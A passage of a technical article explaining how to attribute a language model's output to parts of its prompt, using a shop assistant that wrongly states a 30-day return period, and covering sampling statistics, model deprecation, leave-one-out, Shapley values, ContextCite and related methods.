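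"30 days" appears in 19 of the 20 answers with the pages and in 2 of the 20 without them. These counts are only estimates of the underlying probabilities. A 95% Wilson interval gives a range of probabilities compatible with a count. With p for the observed share, n for the number of runs and z = 1.96, its limits are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

| Version of the prompt | Runs with "30 days" | 95% Wilson interval |
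|---|---|---|
| With pages A and B | 19 of 20 | about 76–99% |
| Without pages A and B | 2 of 20 | about 3–30% |

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), would put the first upper limit above 100 percent.

The intervals are far apart. If the pages made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in ten million experiments. The staff can conclude that pages A and B together make the model say "30 days", though the test doesn't separate their effects. They should also read the 18 other answers from the runs without the pages. If most say that the assistant can't find a return period, deleting the pages will stop the wrong answer without giving customers the right one.

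A single pair of runs, one with the pages and one without, would have shown much less. Suppose "30 days" appears in 90 percent of answers with the pages and 10 percent without. Then 81 percent of such pairs would show "30 days" only in the answer with the pages. In another 9 percent, both answers would say "30 days", and the staff might wrongly conclude that the pages had no effect. Even the expected result is weak evidence, because if the pages had no effect and "30 days" appeared in half of all answers, one pair in four would look the same. The Wilson intervals for that result are 21–100% with the pages and 0–79% without, which overlap across most of their range.

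Smaller effects need many more runs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of runs of each version is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two underlying probabilities. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 takes about 60 runs of each version, and a fall to 0.80 about 200. A fall to 0.88 takes nearly 4,000, and with 2,000 the staff would have only an even chance of detecting it. (The same randomness affects Shapley values computed from regenerated answers.)

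These calculations assume that every run is an independent sample, which a deterministic server can prevent. According to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, the software uses the seed 42 by default, so each run needs its own seed. Otherwise, 20 identical requests would return the same answer 20 times.

### Re-running a rented model

A company that rents its model often can't re-score a logged output. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found that 23 percent of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned log-probabilities. Some closed services return them only for newly generated text.

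*Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) describes a workaround for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers asked the model whether its context supported a given statement, then measured how the log-probabilities of "yes" and "no" shifted when they removed part of the context. They call this a weaker test. The model's judgement of a finished statement may differ from what led the model to write it. For most rented models, counting regenerated answers gives more direct evidence.

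Hidden system prompts are harder to work around, because the provider may have changed them since 2 March. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents involving modified Grok system prompts in 2025. Comparing two sets of 20 runs on the same day still shows how the pages affect the output under the current system prompt, but the rate customers saw in March may not have been 19 out of 20.

Providers can also change the model, software or hardware without telling customers. To detect this, Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the log-probabilities of the reply's first token. These varied between identical requests to GPT-4.1, so the researchers compared averages from two periods. They then repeatedly shuffled the samples between the periods to see how often chance alone would produce as large a difference. In tests on open models, the method could detect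 a single additional training step. The researchers also checked 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months and found likely changes, including nine across 14 endpoints at the provider Fireworks.

At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year. If the shop's provider returned log-probabilities, the shop could run them and know whether the service had changed between the answer on 2 March and the complaint on 7 April. It wouldn't know what had changed, because a new system prompt and a new GPU can both shift the log-probabilities.

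Some changes are public but easy to miss. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI pointed the name "chat-latest" to a newer version. Databricks, a data company that also sells access to other firms' models, announced that it would redirect requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash from 19 November 2026. An old script that requests Gemini 3.6 Flash through Databricks would still run after that date, but its answers would come from Gemini 3.8 Flash.

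Services also withdraw settings needed for a faithful re-run. In *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users report that one of the company's interfaces has deprecated the seed and another doesn't offer it. Microsoft warns that even the same seed and the same system fingerprint (a code for the server's configuration) don't guarantee the same output. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and top-p among the parameters that the company removed from its interface in the version of 21 October 2026, so an analyst using that version can't re-run an output at a logged temperature of 0.2.

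### After a model's retirement

Eventually, the provider switches the model off. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired. On 30 September 2026, it announced that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5, and it did so on 30 November. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further for their own purposes, stop working when the company deprecates the original model.

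A company can have a complete log for a model it can no longer run. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to preserving the weights of its models and hopes to make old ones publicly available again, but hasn't given a date.

Other platforms sometimes keep a model available after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 on its own service on 15 June 2026, while Databricks listed 9 October as the retirement date for its customers. An analyst could have kept re-running logged outputs on Databricks for almost four more months, though that installation may have had different hidden instructions and numerical behaviour.

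When the shop receives notice that a model will be retired, it should test the answers under complaint before the retirement date. Staff can regenerate the disputed answers with and without the suspected pages, re-score them if the service allows it, and save the results with the original record. If they miss that date, they can run the logged prompt on the replacement model to learn whether page A misleads the current assistant, but their only evidence about the 2 March answer would be what is already in the log.

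## Stating the question an attribution answers

The staff can re-score the logged answer, but "Why did the model say 30 days?" is too vague for an attribution method to answer. They could be asking which earlier words made "30" likely to come next, which page supplied the figure, or why the model wrote "30" instead of "14". The same method can give a different set of scores for each question, and every set can be correct.

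Nguyen proposes that anyone who reports attribution scores should state the question behind them in what he calls an Attribution Contract. It has five elements, which spell "SCOPE":

- Score: the number that the attribution divides among the inputs, such as the log-probability of a token.
- Conditioning: everything the analyst holds fixed. The model still reads this text unchanged, but the text can't receive a score.
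- Output: the text to explain, from a single token to the whole answer.
- Process: how the model generates text. Most language models write one token after another. Diffusion language models refine a whole text in several steps, so an analyst can also ask at which step the model settled on "Paris" as the capital of France.
- Eligible features: the inputs that can receive a score.

In Nguyen's translation example, most of the attribution for "noir" goes to "Le chien est" if the prompt and the prefix are both eligible. If the analyst holds the prefix fixed and scores only the prompt, the attribution concentrates on "black". The model, the text and the method are the same in both cases. Under a third contract, the analyst explains the whole French sentence by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, and again only the prompt is eligible.

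Holding "Le chien est" fixed means the scores cover only what the prompt adds once those words are in place. They miss any influence the prompt had through those words.

### How much the choice of question matters

Nguyen tested the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open mixture-of-experts model, which answered 120 questions from a public dataset in at most 16 tokens each. He scored the inputs with integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a path from a neutral baseline to the real input. With every token eligible, the attribution for each new token, ignoring sign, divided on average as follows.

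| Part of the input | Share of attribution |
|---|---|
| Chat template | 36% |
| Prefix | 29% |
| Question | 25% |
| System prompt | 10% |

The chat template consists of the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Much of its share went to the marker for the beginning of the text, which carries no content. An analyst can exclude such tokens in advance. *XU-RS* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, lists the tokens it excludes: special tokens, padding, formatting labels, punctuation and the start of the answer.

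When Nguyen held the prefix fixed and scored only the prompt, the order of the prompt tokens changed too. The rank correlation between the two orders was 0.63, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Only about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens appeared in both top fives. An analyst who wants scores for the prompt alone therefore has to hold the prefix fixed during the analysis, because removing the prefix's scores afterwards can give a different ranking.

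The choice of score also reordered the prompt tokens. Nguyen explained the same output token by its logit, its log-probability and its probability.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Logit and probability | 0.62 |
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 |

A token's logit doesn't depend on the logits of other tokens, but its probability does. The low correlation between attributions for log-probability and probability is more surprising, because the two quantities always rise together, though by different amounts. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 adds 0.69 to the log-probability and only 0.01 to the probability, so integrated gradients weights the same stretch of its path differently for each. An analyst can avoid this problem by removing one source at a time from the full prompt, because probability and log-probability then always rank the sources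 in the same order.

The experiment covers one method, one model and short answers, so the exact shares and correlations may differ in other cases. But it shows that two reports can list different words in a prompt as the most important because they explain different numbers.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Attribution scores for the prefix, the model's own earlier words, can be correct because those words help to predict the next one, but they don't show that the prompt was unimportant. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading these scores as a measure of the prompt's importance. For example, someone who saw 29 percent for the prefix and 25 percent for the question might conclude that the model relied on its own words at least as much as on what the user asked.

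Nguyen returns to the example of a person debugging a summary that contains an invented detail. The person scores the source document together with the part of the summary that precedes the error. Most of the attribution goes to the summary's own words, so the person concludes that the document played no part, and changes how the model generates text. But if a passage in the document misled the model, the next summary could contain the same error.

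To find out, she should explain only the false words, hold the summary before them fixed, and score only passages in the document. A high score would give her a reason to look at that passage. She should check the size of the scores as well as their order, because some passage will always rank first, even if the detail came from knowledge stored in the model's weights and no passage had much effect.

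The shop's staff could make the same mistake by explaining "days", which the prefix makes almost certain, instead of "30". They might then blame the model and leave page A online.

### Why this word and not another

Many inputs make a word more likely without explaining why the model preferred it to a similar word. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, continued with "barking". Ordinary methods usually gave the highest score to the last word, "from", which calls for a verb ending in "-ing". When Yin and Neubig asked why the model had predicted "barking" instead of "crying", "dog" stood out, and when they asked why it had predicted "barking" instead of "walking", "stop" did.

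A contrastive question like this has a target, the word the model wrote, and a foil, the word it could have written instead. With log-probabilities, the contrastive influence of a source s on "30" as against "14" is

[log p("30") − log p("14")] with s − [log p("30") − log p("14")] without s

Suppose the shop's system prompt also tells the assistant to give exact figures. The table compares removing this instruction with removing pages A and B. The probabilities are invented.

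| Prompt | "30" | "14" | Influence on "30" | Influence on "30" as against "14" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.90 | 0.04 | – | – |
| Without pages A and B | 0.15 | 0.40 | 1.79 | 4.09 |
| Without the instruction | 0.45 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0 |

The instruction makes any figure more likely, so its influence disappears in the contrastive question. The pages' influence grows because they also made the correct answer ten times less likely. A contrastive question also gives the same result with logits as with log-probabilities, because the part that depends on all other tokens cancels out.

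Yin and Neubig tested whether such explanations help people predict a model's behaviour. Ten graduate students in machine learning saw a text and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had favoured. Without an explanation, they were right 61.4 percent of the time. With scores from a gradient method, their accuracy was 64.0 percent for ordinary explanations and 65.6 percent for contrastive ones. With scores from erasing words, it was 63.1 and 64.6 percent. These gains are small, but the students rated contrastive explanations from erasure as useful 65 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for ordinary ones.

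A contrastive question needs a sensible foil, and many real errors don't have one. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed failures of small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks. For each failure, the researchers looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that put the model back on course. They found a clean pair in only 17 to 41 percent of failures, depending on the benchmark, partly because their rules were strict. Even with a clean pair, the scores were informative only for some failures. The returns answer is an easy case because it differs from the correct answer by a single token. If the assistant had instead left out a warning about worn shoes, there would be no wrong token to compare with a foil.

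### Choosing the sources

Scoring every token separately gives the most detail, but single tokens often mean little. The documentation of Captum, an open-source attribution library, uses a prompt about a lawyer named Dave who lives in Palm Coast, Florida. The model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, breaks "Palm" into "Pal" and "m", and a separate score for "m" would be uninformative. Replacing only "Palm" would also produce a town that may not exist. Captum therefore lets analysts define words, phrases or sentences as sources and group those that belong together, such as a city and its state, as *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes. The shop should group pages A and B, since removing either alone might hardly change the answer.

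Smaller sources also take more work. Removing each token in the logged prompt once would take 6,140 changed prompts, while removing each page once takes three. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) starts with large sources and then divides them into smaller ones. The staff could score the pages first and then score only the sentences of pages A and B.

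Monteiro Paes and colleagues also deal with a model that returns only text. They use functions called scalarizers to turn its answers into numbers. The staff used a simple scalarizer when they counted regenerated answers, scoring each one 1 if it said "30 days" and 0 if it didn't.

### Choosing the baseline

Every attribution compares the real input with something else. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) sum up this choice in the question "Compared to what?" They argue that every method makes assumptions about the comparison, so researchers should report them. In the example about Dave, "Palm Coast" made "playing golf" more likely than "Seattle" did, and "hiking" less likely. Compared with another town full of golf courses, "Palm Coast" might not have made "playing golf" any more likely.

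The shop has at least two reasonable baselines. Deleting pages A and B lowers the log-probability of "30 days" by 1.79, which measures the effect of having the pages in the prompt. If the staff correct both pages to 14 days instead, the probability might fall to 0.02, a drop of 3.81 in log-probability. This second comparison measures the effect of the wrong figure and tests the repair the shop is most likely to make.

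Gradient methods work on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model, so they need a numerical baseline. A common choice is an embedding of zeros. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), by Nguyen and colleagues at the AI company Guide Labs, models that generate one token at a time never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. The Guide Labs model uses a mask token that represented missing text throughout its training. Nguyen's OLMoE experiment used zeros, so this objection also applies to the shares of 29 and 25 percent.

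*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) compared zero, mask, padding and average embeddings as baselines and chose zero. The mask did worst in tests that removed or kept the highest-scoring words. Since a baseline that makes sense in principle can still perform poorly, an analyst should try at least two and report whether the top sources stay the same.

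### The full question, and what Captum fills in

The table lists the choices for the returns answer. The last column gives Captum's defaults, according to its *LLM Attribution Classes*, its *Utilities* and the library's source code.

| Choice | Returns answer | Default in Captum |
|---|---|---|
| Score | Log-probability | Log-probability |
| Held fixed | System prompt, customer's question, "You can return them within" | Earlier tokens of the answer |
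| Output | "30 days" in answer 48213 | A new answer of up to 25 tokens, written by greedy decoding |
| Process | One token after another, re-scoring the logged answer | One token after another |
| Eligible inputs | Pages A, B and C | Every token of the prompt, or every segment the analyst has marked |
| Source size | Whole pages, with A and B as one source | Each token or marked segment separately |
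| Baseline | The same prompt with the source deleted | Token number 0 for tokens, empty text for segments |

The full question for pages A and B is how much deleting both from the logged prompt lowers the log-probability that shop-model-2026-02-01 gives to "30 days" in answer 48213, with the rest of the prompt and the words "You can return them within" unchanged. Deleting both pages lowers it by 1.79.

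Mistakes are most likely with the default output. If the staff don't supply the logged answer, Captum generates a new one and explains that instead, and the new answer may not mention 30 days. If they supply the logged answer as text, the tokenizer may add a beginning-of-text marker, which Captum treats as part of the answer unless set to skip it. Supplying the logged token IDs without this marker avoids the problem. The staff should also supply the whole sentence and read off the scores for "30" and "days". If they supply only "30 days", the scores will explain why an answer might begin with those words.

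Captum's source code passes the earlier answer tokens (the prefix) to the model unchanged and drops any scores for them before returning the results. Nguyen, however, groups Captum with tools that typically count the prefix among the eligible inputs, so someone who relied on his description would look for the prefix's share in results that never include it.

The default baseline can also mislead. Captum's documentation describes token number 0 as a common choice for an unknown word, but in GPT-2's vocabulary that token is an exclamation mark. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) describes its baseline for integrated gradients only as Captum's default, so readers must check the software to learn what the scores are measured against. *DeltaTrace* (2026) is easier to interpret because it specifies the output, the fixed response tokens,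 the scored positions and the baseline, which is the embedding of the end-of-text marker.

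## Removing parts of the input and measuring the change

The staff now have an exact question, which they can answer by removing sources from the logged prompt and re-scoring the answer. Researchers call this ablation. Different ablations can produce very different scores for the same page.

The earlier figures covered only the removal of pages A and B together. To compare methods, the staff need the probability of "30 days" for every combination of pages. The table gives new invented probabilities, in which either page alone makes "30 days" almost as likely as both pages together do.

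| Returns pages in the prompt | Probability of "30 days" | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| Only A, or only B | 0.90 | −0.11 |
| Neither | 0.10 | −2.30 |

Page C has no effect, so each row holds with or without it.

### One source at a time

Leave-one-out removes each source in turn and scores it by how far the log-probability of the original answer falls. This takes one model run per source plus one for the complete prompt, so a prompt with three sources takes four runs. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) calls leave-one-out perhaps the simplest and most interpretable definition of importance.

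In the returns example it fails because pages A and B repeat each other. Removing either lowers the probability only from 0.95 to 0.90, so each scores 0.05, and page C scores 0. Removing A and B together gives a score of 2.25.

Redundancy can also hide an attack. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One text in its context gives the date, and another contains a planted instruction to output the same date. Removing either text alone changes the output little, so leave-one-out gives the planted instruction a low score.

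An analyst can also put each source into the prompt alone, which tests whether that source was sufficient for the answer. Page A by itself raises the probability of "30 days" from 0.10 to 0.90, and so does page B, so this test identifies both. It fails when the model has to combine sources. In another example from Wang, Zou and colleagues, one text says that Alice is taller than Bob and another that Bob is taller than Charlie. Neither alone supports the answer "Alice is taller than Charlie". Leave-one-out handles this case well because it tests whether a source was necessary, and removing either text leaves the answer unsupported.

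Deleting text can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence makes "He" refer to John instead of Charlie. For collections of short documents, they kept a document's title in the prompt as long as any of its sentences remained. Whole pages are less likely than sentences to depend on each other in this way.

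### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's earnings among its members according to what each one adds. For attribution, the members are the sources and the earnings are the log-probability of the answer. With n sources, and v(S) for the log-probability when the prompt contains only the sources in the set S, the Shapley value of a source s is

φ(s) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with s) − v(S) ]

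The sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain s, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the sources in S come before s. A source's Shapley value is therefore the average, over all orders, of the amount it adds when the analyst puts the sources into the prompt one by one.

Three pages can be added in six orders. In three of them, page A comes before page B and adds 2.20, which is the step from 0.10 to 0.90. In the other three, page A comes after page B and adds only 0.05. Page A's average is 1.13. Page B also gets 1.13, and page C gets 0.

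Shapley values have useful mathematical guarantees. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examine three of them:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the difference between the full prompt and the prompt without any of the sources. Here that is 2.25, apart from rounding.
- Symmetry: two sources that add the same amount to every combination get the same score.
- Null player: a source that never adds anything gets zero.

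Leave-one-out lacks efficiency, meaning that its scores need not add up to the joint effect of the sources. Its scores for the pages add up to 0.11, a twentieth of their joint effect. The sum can also be too large. Naudot and colleagues construct a case in which two sources have no effect separately but an effect of 1 together. Leave-one-out gives each source a score of 1, so the scores add up to twice the joint effect.

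Shapley values also have a problem with redundancy, because copies share the credit. If twenty pages gave the same wrong period and their joint effect was still 2.25, each would score about 0.11. An instruction worth 0.69 would rank above every page, although the pages together had about three times its effect. Treating the copies as one source avoids this, but the analyst has to notice them first.

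The other problem is that the exact calculation needs a run for every combination of sources, which means 8 runs for three pages, 1,024 for ten and about 3 × 10²⁹ for 98 sentences. Analysts therefore usually average over a random sample of orders, each of which takes about one run per source. Wang, Zou and colleagues note that the estimates are poor unless the sample is large, which takes a lot of computation.

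### LIME and ContextCite

LIME, originally developed for classifiers in 2016, removes several sources at random and records how the output changes. After many such ablations, it fits a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts the output from the list of sources that remained. The formula is linear, and each source's coefficient is its attribution score. LIME gives more weight to ablations that stay close to the original input. Kernel SHAP, a variant, uses weights that make the coefficients estimate Shapley values.

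ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, adapts LIME to generated text and weights all ablations equally. It works as follows:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Make a changed version of the context by keeping or removing each source with a probability of one half. Repeat this, for instance 32 times.
3. Re-score the original statement under each version.
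4. Convert each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)).
5. Fit a linear model that predicts this number from the sources that remained. Use LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large coefficients and sets many small ones to exactly zero.
6. Read off the coefficients as attribution scores.

The quantity in step 4 is the logit of a probability. The raw scores inside a language model are also called logits, but the analyst can compute this one from the probability alone. A linear model can predict values below 0 or above 1, which are impossible for a probability. In the returns example, a linear model fitted directly to the probabilities would predict 1.14 for the prompt with both pages. Fitting the model to logits avoids this problem because logits can take any value.

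Fitting the linear model to the logits of all eight combinations, without the LASSO penalty, gives pages A and B a score of 2.57 each and page C a score of 0. The penalty would slightly lower the scores for A and B. The table shows how well the fitted model predicts the probabilities.

| Returns pages in the prompt | True probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Only A, or only B | 0.90 | 0.78 |
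| Neither | 0.10 | 0.22 |

The linear model ranks the pages correctly, but its predictions are wrong because it assumes that page A always adds the same amount. Page A actually adds a lot without page B and little with it. The 2.57 isn't comparable to the Shapley value of 1.13 because the units differ. The same linear model would also give each page 1.13 if it were fitted to log-probabilities.

ContextCite needs few ablations because most statements depend on few sources. The number of ablations grows in proportion to the number of relevant sources, but only with the logarithm of the total number of sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with an answer by Llama-3-8B about the weather in Antarctica. The context had 98 sentences, and 32 ablations were enough for an accurate linear surrogate. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the answer. The effect of removing both was about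 the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so the linear surrogate fitted well.

The analyst can use the same 32 runs to explain every other statement in the answer by reading off different tokens. Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared their estimator with Kernel SHAP on up to 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and found that theirs identified sources with larger effects, especially with few ablations. Scores for single words predicted the effect of ablations less well than scores for sentences. The researchers suggest that an answer may depend on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do.

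They also suspect that the linear model fails when many sources repeat the same information, and simple arithmetic supports this. If any one of m copies is enough for the answer, an ablation affects it only when all m copies are missing, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᵐ. With two copies, about 8 of 32 ablations remove both. The chance that none of the 32 removes every copy is 36 percent with five copies and 97 percent with ten. When none does, the answer's probability does not change, and every copy scores about zero.

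Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend holding out some ablations and checking whether the surrogate predicts their effects. This would expose the poor fit for pages A and B. It wouldn't reveal the problem with ten copies, because the held-out ablations would also almost never remove all ten, so the surrogate would still predict them well. The staff should search the prompt for repeated statements before they trust a row of zeros.

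### When sources need each other

Suppose page A instead said "Members can return any order within 30 days" and page B said "Every online customer is a member". The model needs both pages to conclude that the customer has 30 days. Let the probability of that answer be 0.90 with both pages and 0.10 with one or neither. The table compares this case with the original one, in which the pages repeat each other.

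| Measure | Pages repeat each other | Pages need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Removing both | 2.25 | 2.20 |
| Leave-one-out, each page | 0.05 | 2.20 |
| Each page alone | 2.20 | 0 |
| Shapley value, each page | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| Linear fit on logits, each page | 2.57 | 2.20 |

The Shapley values are almost the same in both cases, but the shop has to act differently. The staff must correct both pages if they repeat each other, but can change either one if the wrong answer depends on both. A single number per page can't distinguish these cases, however accurately the staff compute it.

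They can recover it by adding a term for the pair. With a = 1 if page A is in the prompt and 0 if not, and b likewise for page B, the log-probability of "30 days" is

- −2.30 + 2.20a + 2.20b − 2.14ab when the pages repeat each other
- −2.30 + 2.20ab when they need each other

The last coefficient measures the interaction. A negative value means the pages together add less than the sum of what each adds alone, and a positive value means they add more. For a single pair, the staff need only four runs: with both pages, without A, without B and without either.

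Long prompts have too many pairs of inputs to test one by one. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, not counting larger groups. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) report that earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, while their method, *SPEX*, handles about 1,000. SPEX relies on most interactions being negligible. It uses a Fourier transform to write the output as a sum of terms that depend on which inputs are present, then recovers the few large terms from a selected set of ablations. In tests on three long-context datasets that require the model to combine inputs, SPEX reconstructed the model's outputs on large inputs up to 20 percent better than methods that score inputs separately. Kang and colleagues also applied it to GPT-4o mini, a closed model. A follow-up, *ProxySPEX* (2025), aims to reduce the number of model runs needed.

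Kang and colleagues chose tasks where interactions were bound to be important, so the gain may be smaller than their "up to" figure on other tasks. Scoring pairs would have helped little in the Antarctica example, where the effects simply added up. An analyst can score single sources first, then test interactions only among the highest-scoring ones and any sources that contain the same claim, since copies may have low scores.

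### Searching long prompts faster

Liu and colleagues made leave-one-out faster by combining several techniques. One is to store the model's internal results and reuse them. A language model processes each token using only that token and those before it, so removing a source leaves all the internal results before it unchanged. Reusing these results saves about half the computation and changes the scores only by rounding errors.

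Their other techniques are approximations. Hierarchical attribution first scores whole paragraphs by removing them. With ten paragraphs, an analyst could then build a prompt from only the two highest-scoring ones and remove its sentences one at a time. Proxy modelling uses a small model to re-score a large model's answer. On examples from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, the scores of Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correlated strongly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model. The analyst can also use the small model only to discard unlikely sources, then score the rest with the large one. When Liu and colleagues discarded half the sources this way, the remaining half contained 90 percent of the important ones.

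Together, these techniques can make leave-one-out more than 300 times faster, and scoring an answer then takes less time than writing it. The small model needs only the text of the answer, so a company that rents a closed model could in principle use an open one as its proxy. However, Liu and colleagues chose small models from the same family as the large one. A model from another developer may have learned different facts in training, and might give "30 days" a high probability without pages A and B even if the shop's model wouldn't.

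The speed-up also keeps the weakness of leave-one-out, since Liu and colleagues judge it by how well it matches the exact leave-one-out scores. If pages A and B are separate groups, removing either changes little, and the hierarchical search may discard both. If they are in the same group, removing the group reveals their joint effect of 2.25, but removing its parts one at a time again shows little change. The method assumes that the scores of a paragraph's sentences roughly add up to the paragraph's score. The sum and the paragraph's score had a correlation of 0.97 on the HotpotQA examples, but repeated sentences break the assumption.

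TracLLM also works from large groups to small ones, but an analyst can combine it with Shapley values or another scoring method. She decides how many texts to look for, say five, and the search proceeds as follows:

1. Divide the context into twice that number of groups, so ten.
2. Score each group.
3. Keep the five highest-scoring groups and discard the others.
4. Split every remaining group in half, and repeat from step 2 until each group contains a single text.

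With 200 texts, this takes at most six rounds and 60 group scores.

Wang, Zou and colleagues also change how they average. In their example about height, the text about Alice and Bob adds much more when the text about Bob and Charlie is already there. An ordinary Shapley value averages such informative cases with many uninformative ones, so TracLLM averages only the largest additions, for instance the top 20 percent. In the returns example, pages A and B would then each score 2.20 instead of 1.13. With twenty copies, each copy comes first in only 5 percent of orders, but its score would still rise from 0.11 to about 0.56.

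These scores are good for finding sources that may have influenced the output, but they no longer measure how much each source contributed, because the scores of A and B now add up to 4.39, almost twice their joint effect. Averaging only the largest values can also inflate the scores of irrelevant texts if the measurements are noisy, as they are when an analyst counts regenerated answers.

Such a search could explain why Google's AI Overviews suggested putting glue in pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off. The context contained a joke comment from Reddit. Wang, Zou and colleagues report that TracLLM can identify such comments. However, many of their other tests used texts that an attacker had planted, which may be easier to find than an outdated page written in good faith.

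### When the model returns only text

All the methods so far need a number for each ablation. If a provider returns only text, an analyst has to regenerate the answer and convert it to a number with a scalarizer. MExGen, a framework by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, offers several scalarizers that measure how similar the new text is to the original. One compares numerical representations of the two texts, and another uses a model to judge whether one text implies the other. For the returns answer, counting occurrences of "30 days" is better. "You can return them within 14 days" differs from the original by one number, so a general similarity score would probably barely change.

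At each level of its coarse-to-fine scoring, MExGen keeps the number of runs proportional to the number of units, using one of two main methods:

- C-LIME is a version of LIME that uses, for example, ten ablations per unit and removes only a few units at a time.
- L-SHAP calculates a Shapley-like score but removes only units close to the one it is scoring.

Both restrictions make redundancy harder to detect. If C-LIME removed only one page at a time, its results would match those of leave-one-out. If page B lay outside page A's neighbourhood, L-SHAP would always leave page B in the prompt, and page A would score only 0.05.

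Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared these methods with leave-one-out and with PartitionSHAP, the default method for text in a widely used library. They removed the top-ranked tokens, up to 20 percent of the total, and measured how far the output moved from the original. Higher numbers in the table mean the method found text that influenced the output more. Numbers in different rows aren't comparable.

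| Task and model | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM summaries, DistilBart | 14.7 | 14.7 | 14.1 | 10.7 |
| XSUM summaries, Flan-UL2 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 18.4 | 20.0 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, DistilBart | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries, Flan-UL2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| SQuAD questions, Flan-T5-Large | 61.2 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 59.4 |

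C-LIME is best or joint best in four of the five rows, but its lead over plain leave-one-out is often small. The models are also old and small by current standards. For a long article with one main statement to explain, leave-one-out may be good enough.

The tests also compared ways of turning outputs into numbers. Scores based on log-probabilities performed best across different measures, so Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend using them where they are available. Among the text-only measures, BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, came closest to the log-probability scores.

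In a survey of 88 people who work with language models at a large technology company, participants thought BERTScore explained summaries more faithfully than log-probabilities did. They also preferred C-LIME to L-SHAP, but had no clear preference between scores for sentences and for smaller units. The survey measured how convincing the explanations looked, not whether they were right.

### Shapley values with random outputs

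Regenerated answers vary from run to run, and Naudot and colleagues worked out which of the three Shapley guarantees survive this.

| Method | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley, with a new answer for every comparison | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley, with one stored result per combination | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley within a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

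Efficiency depends on using the same result for a prompt wherever it appears in the calculation. The prompt with only page A is the "with" case when the analyst measures what page A adds to an empty prompt, and the "without" case when she measures what page B adds to page A. Its result cancels out of the total if she uses the same one both times, but if she generates a new answer each time, the two results can differ and the scores may not add up. Storing each result also reduces the number of runs for three pages from 24 to 8.

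The sliding-window version needs fewer model runs because it calculates Shapley values only among neighbouring sources and keeps everything outside the window in the prompt. With a window of two pages, the first window covers pages A and B, and the second covers B and C. A and B both score 1.13 in the first window, but B scores 0.05 in the second because A is then always present. B's average is therefore 0.59, about half of A's score, although A and B have the same effect.

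The "yes" entries in the table apply only if the measured results meet the condition, so a page gets zero if adding it made no measurable difference in any comparison. When outputs are random, even a useless page will rarely meet that condition. Storing one answer per combination doesn't remove the randomness, and Naudot and colleagues warn that it can make the model look more consistent than it is.

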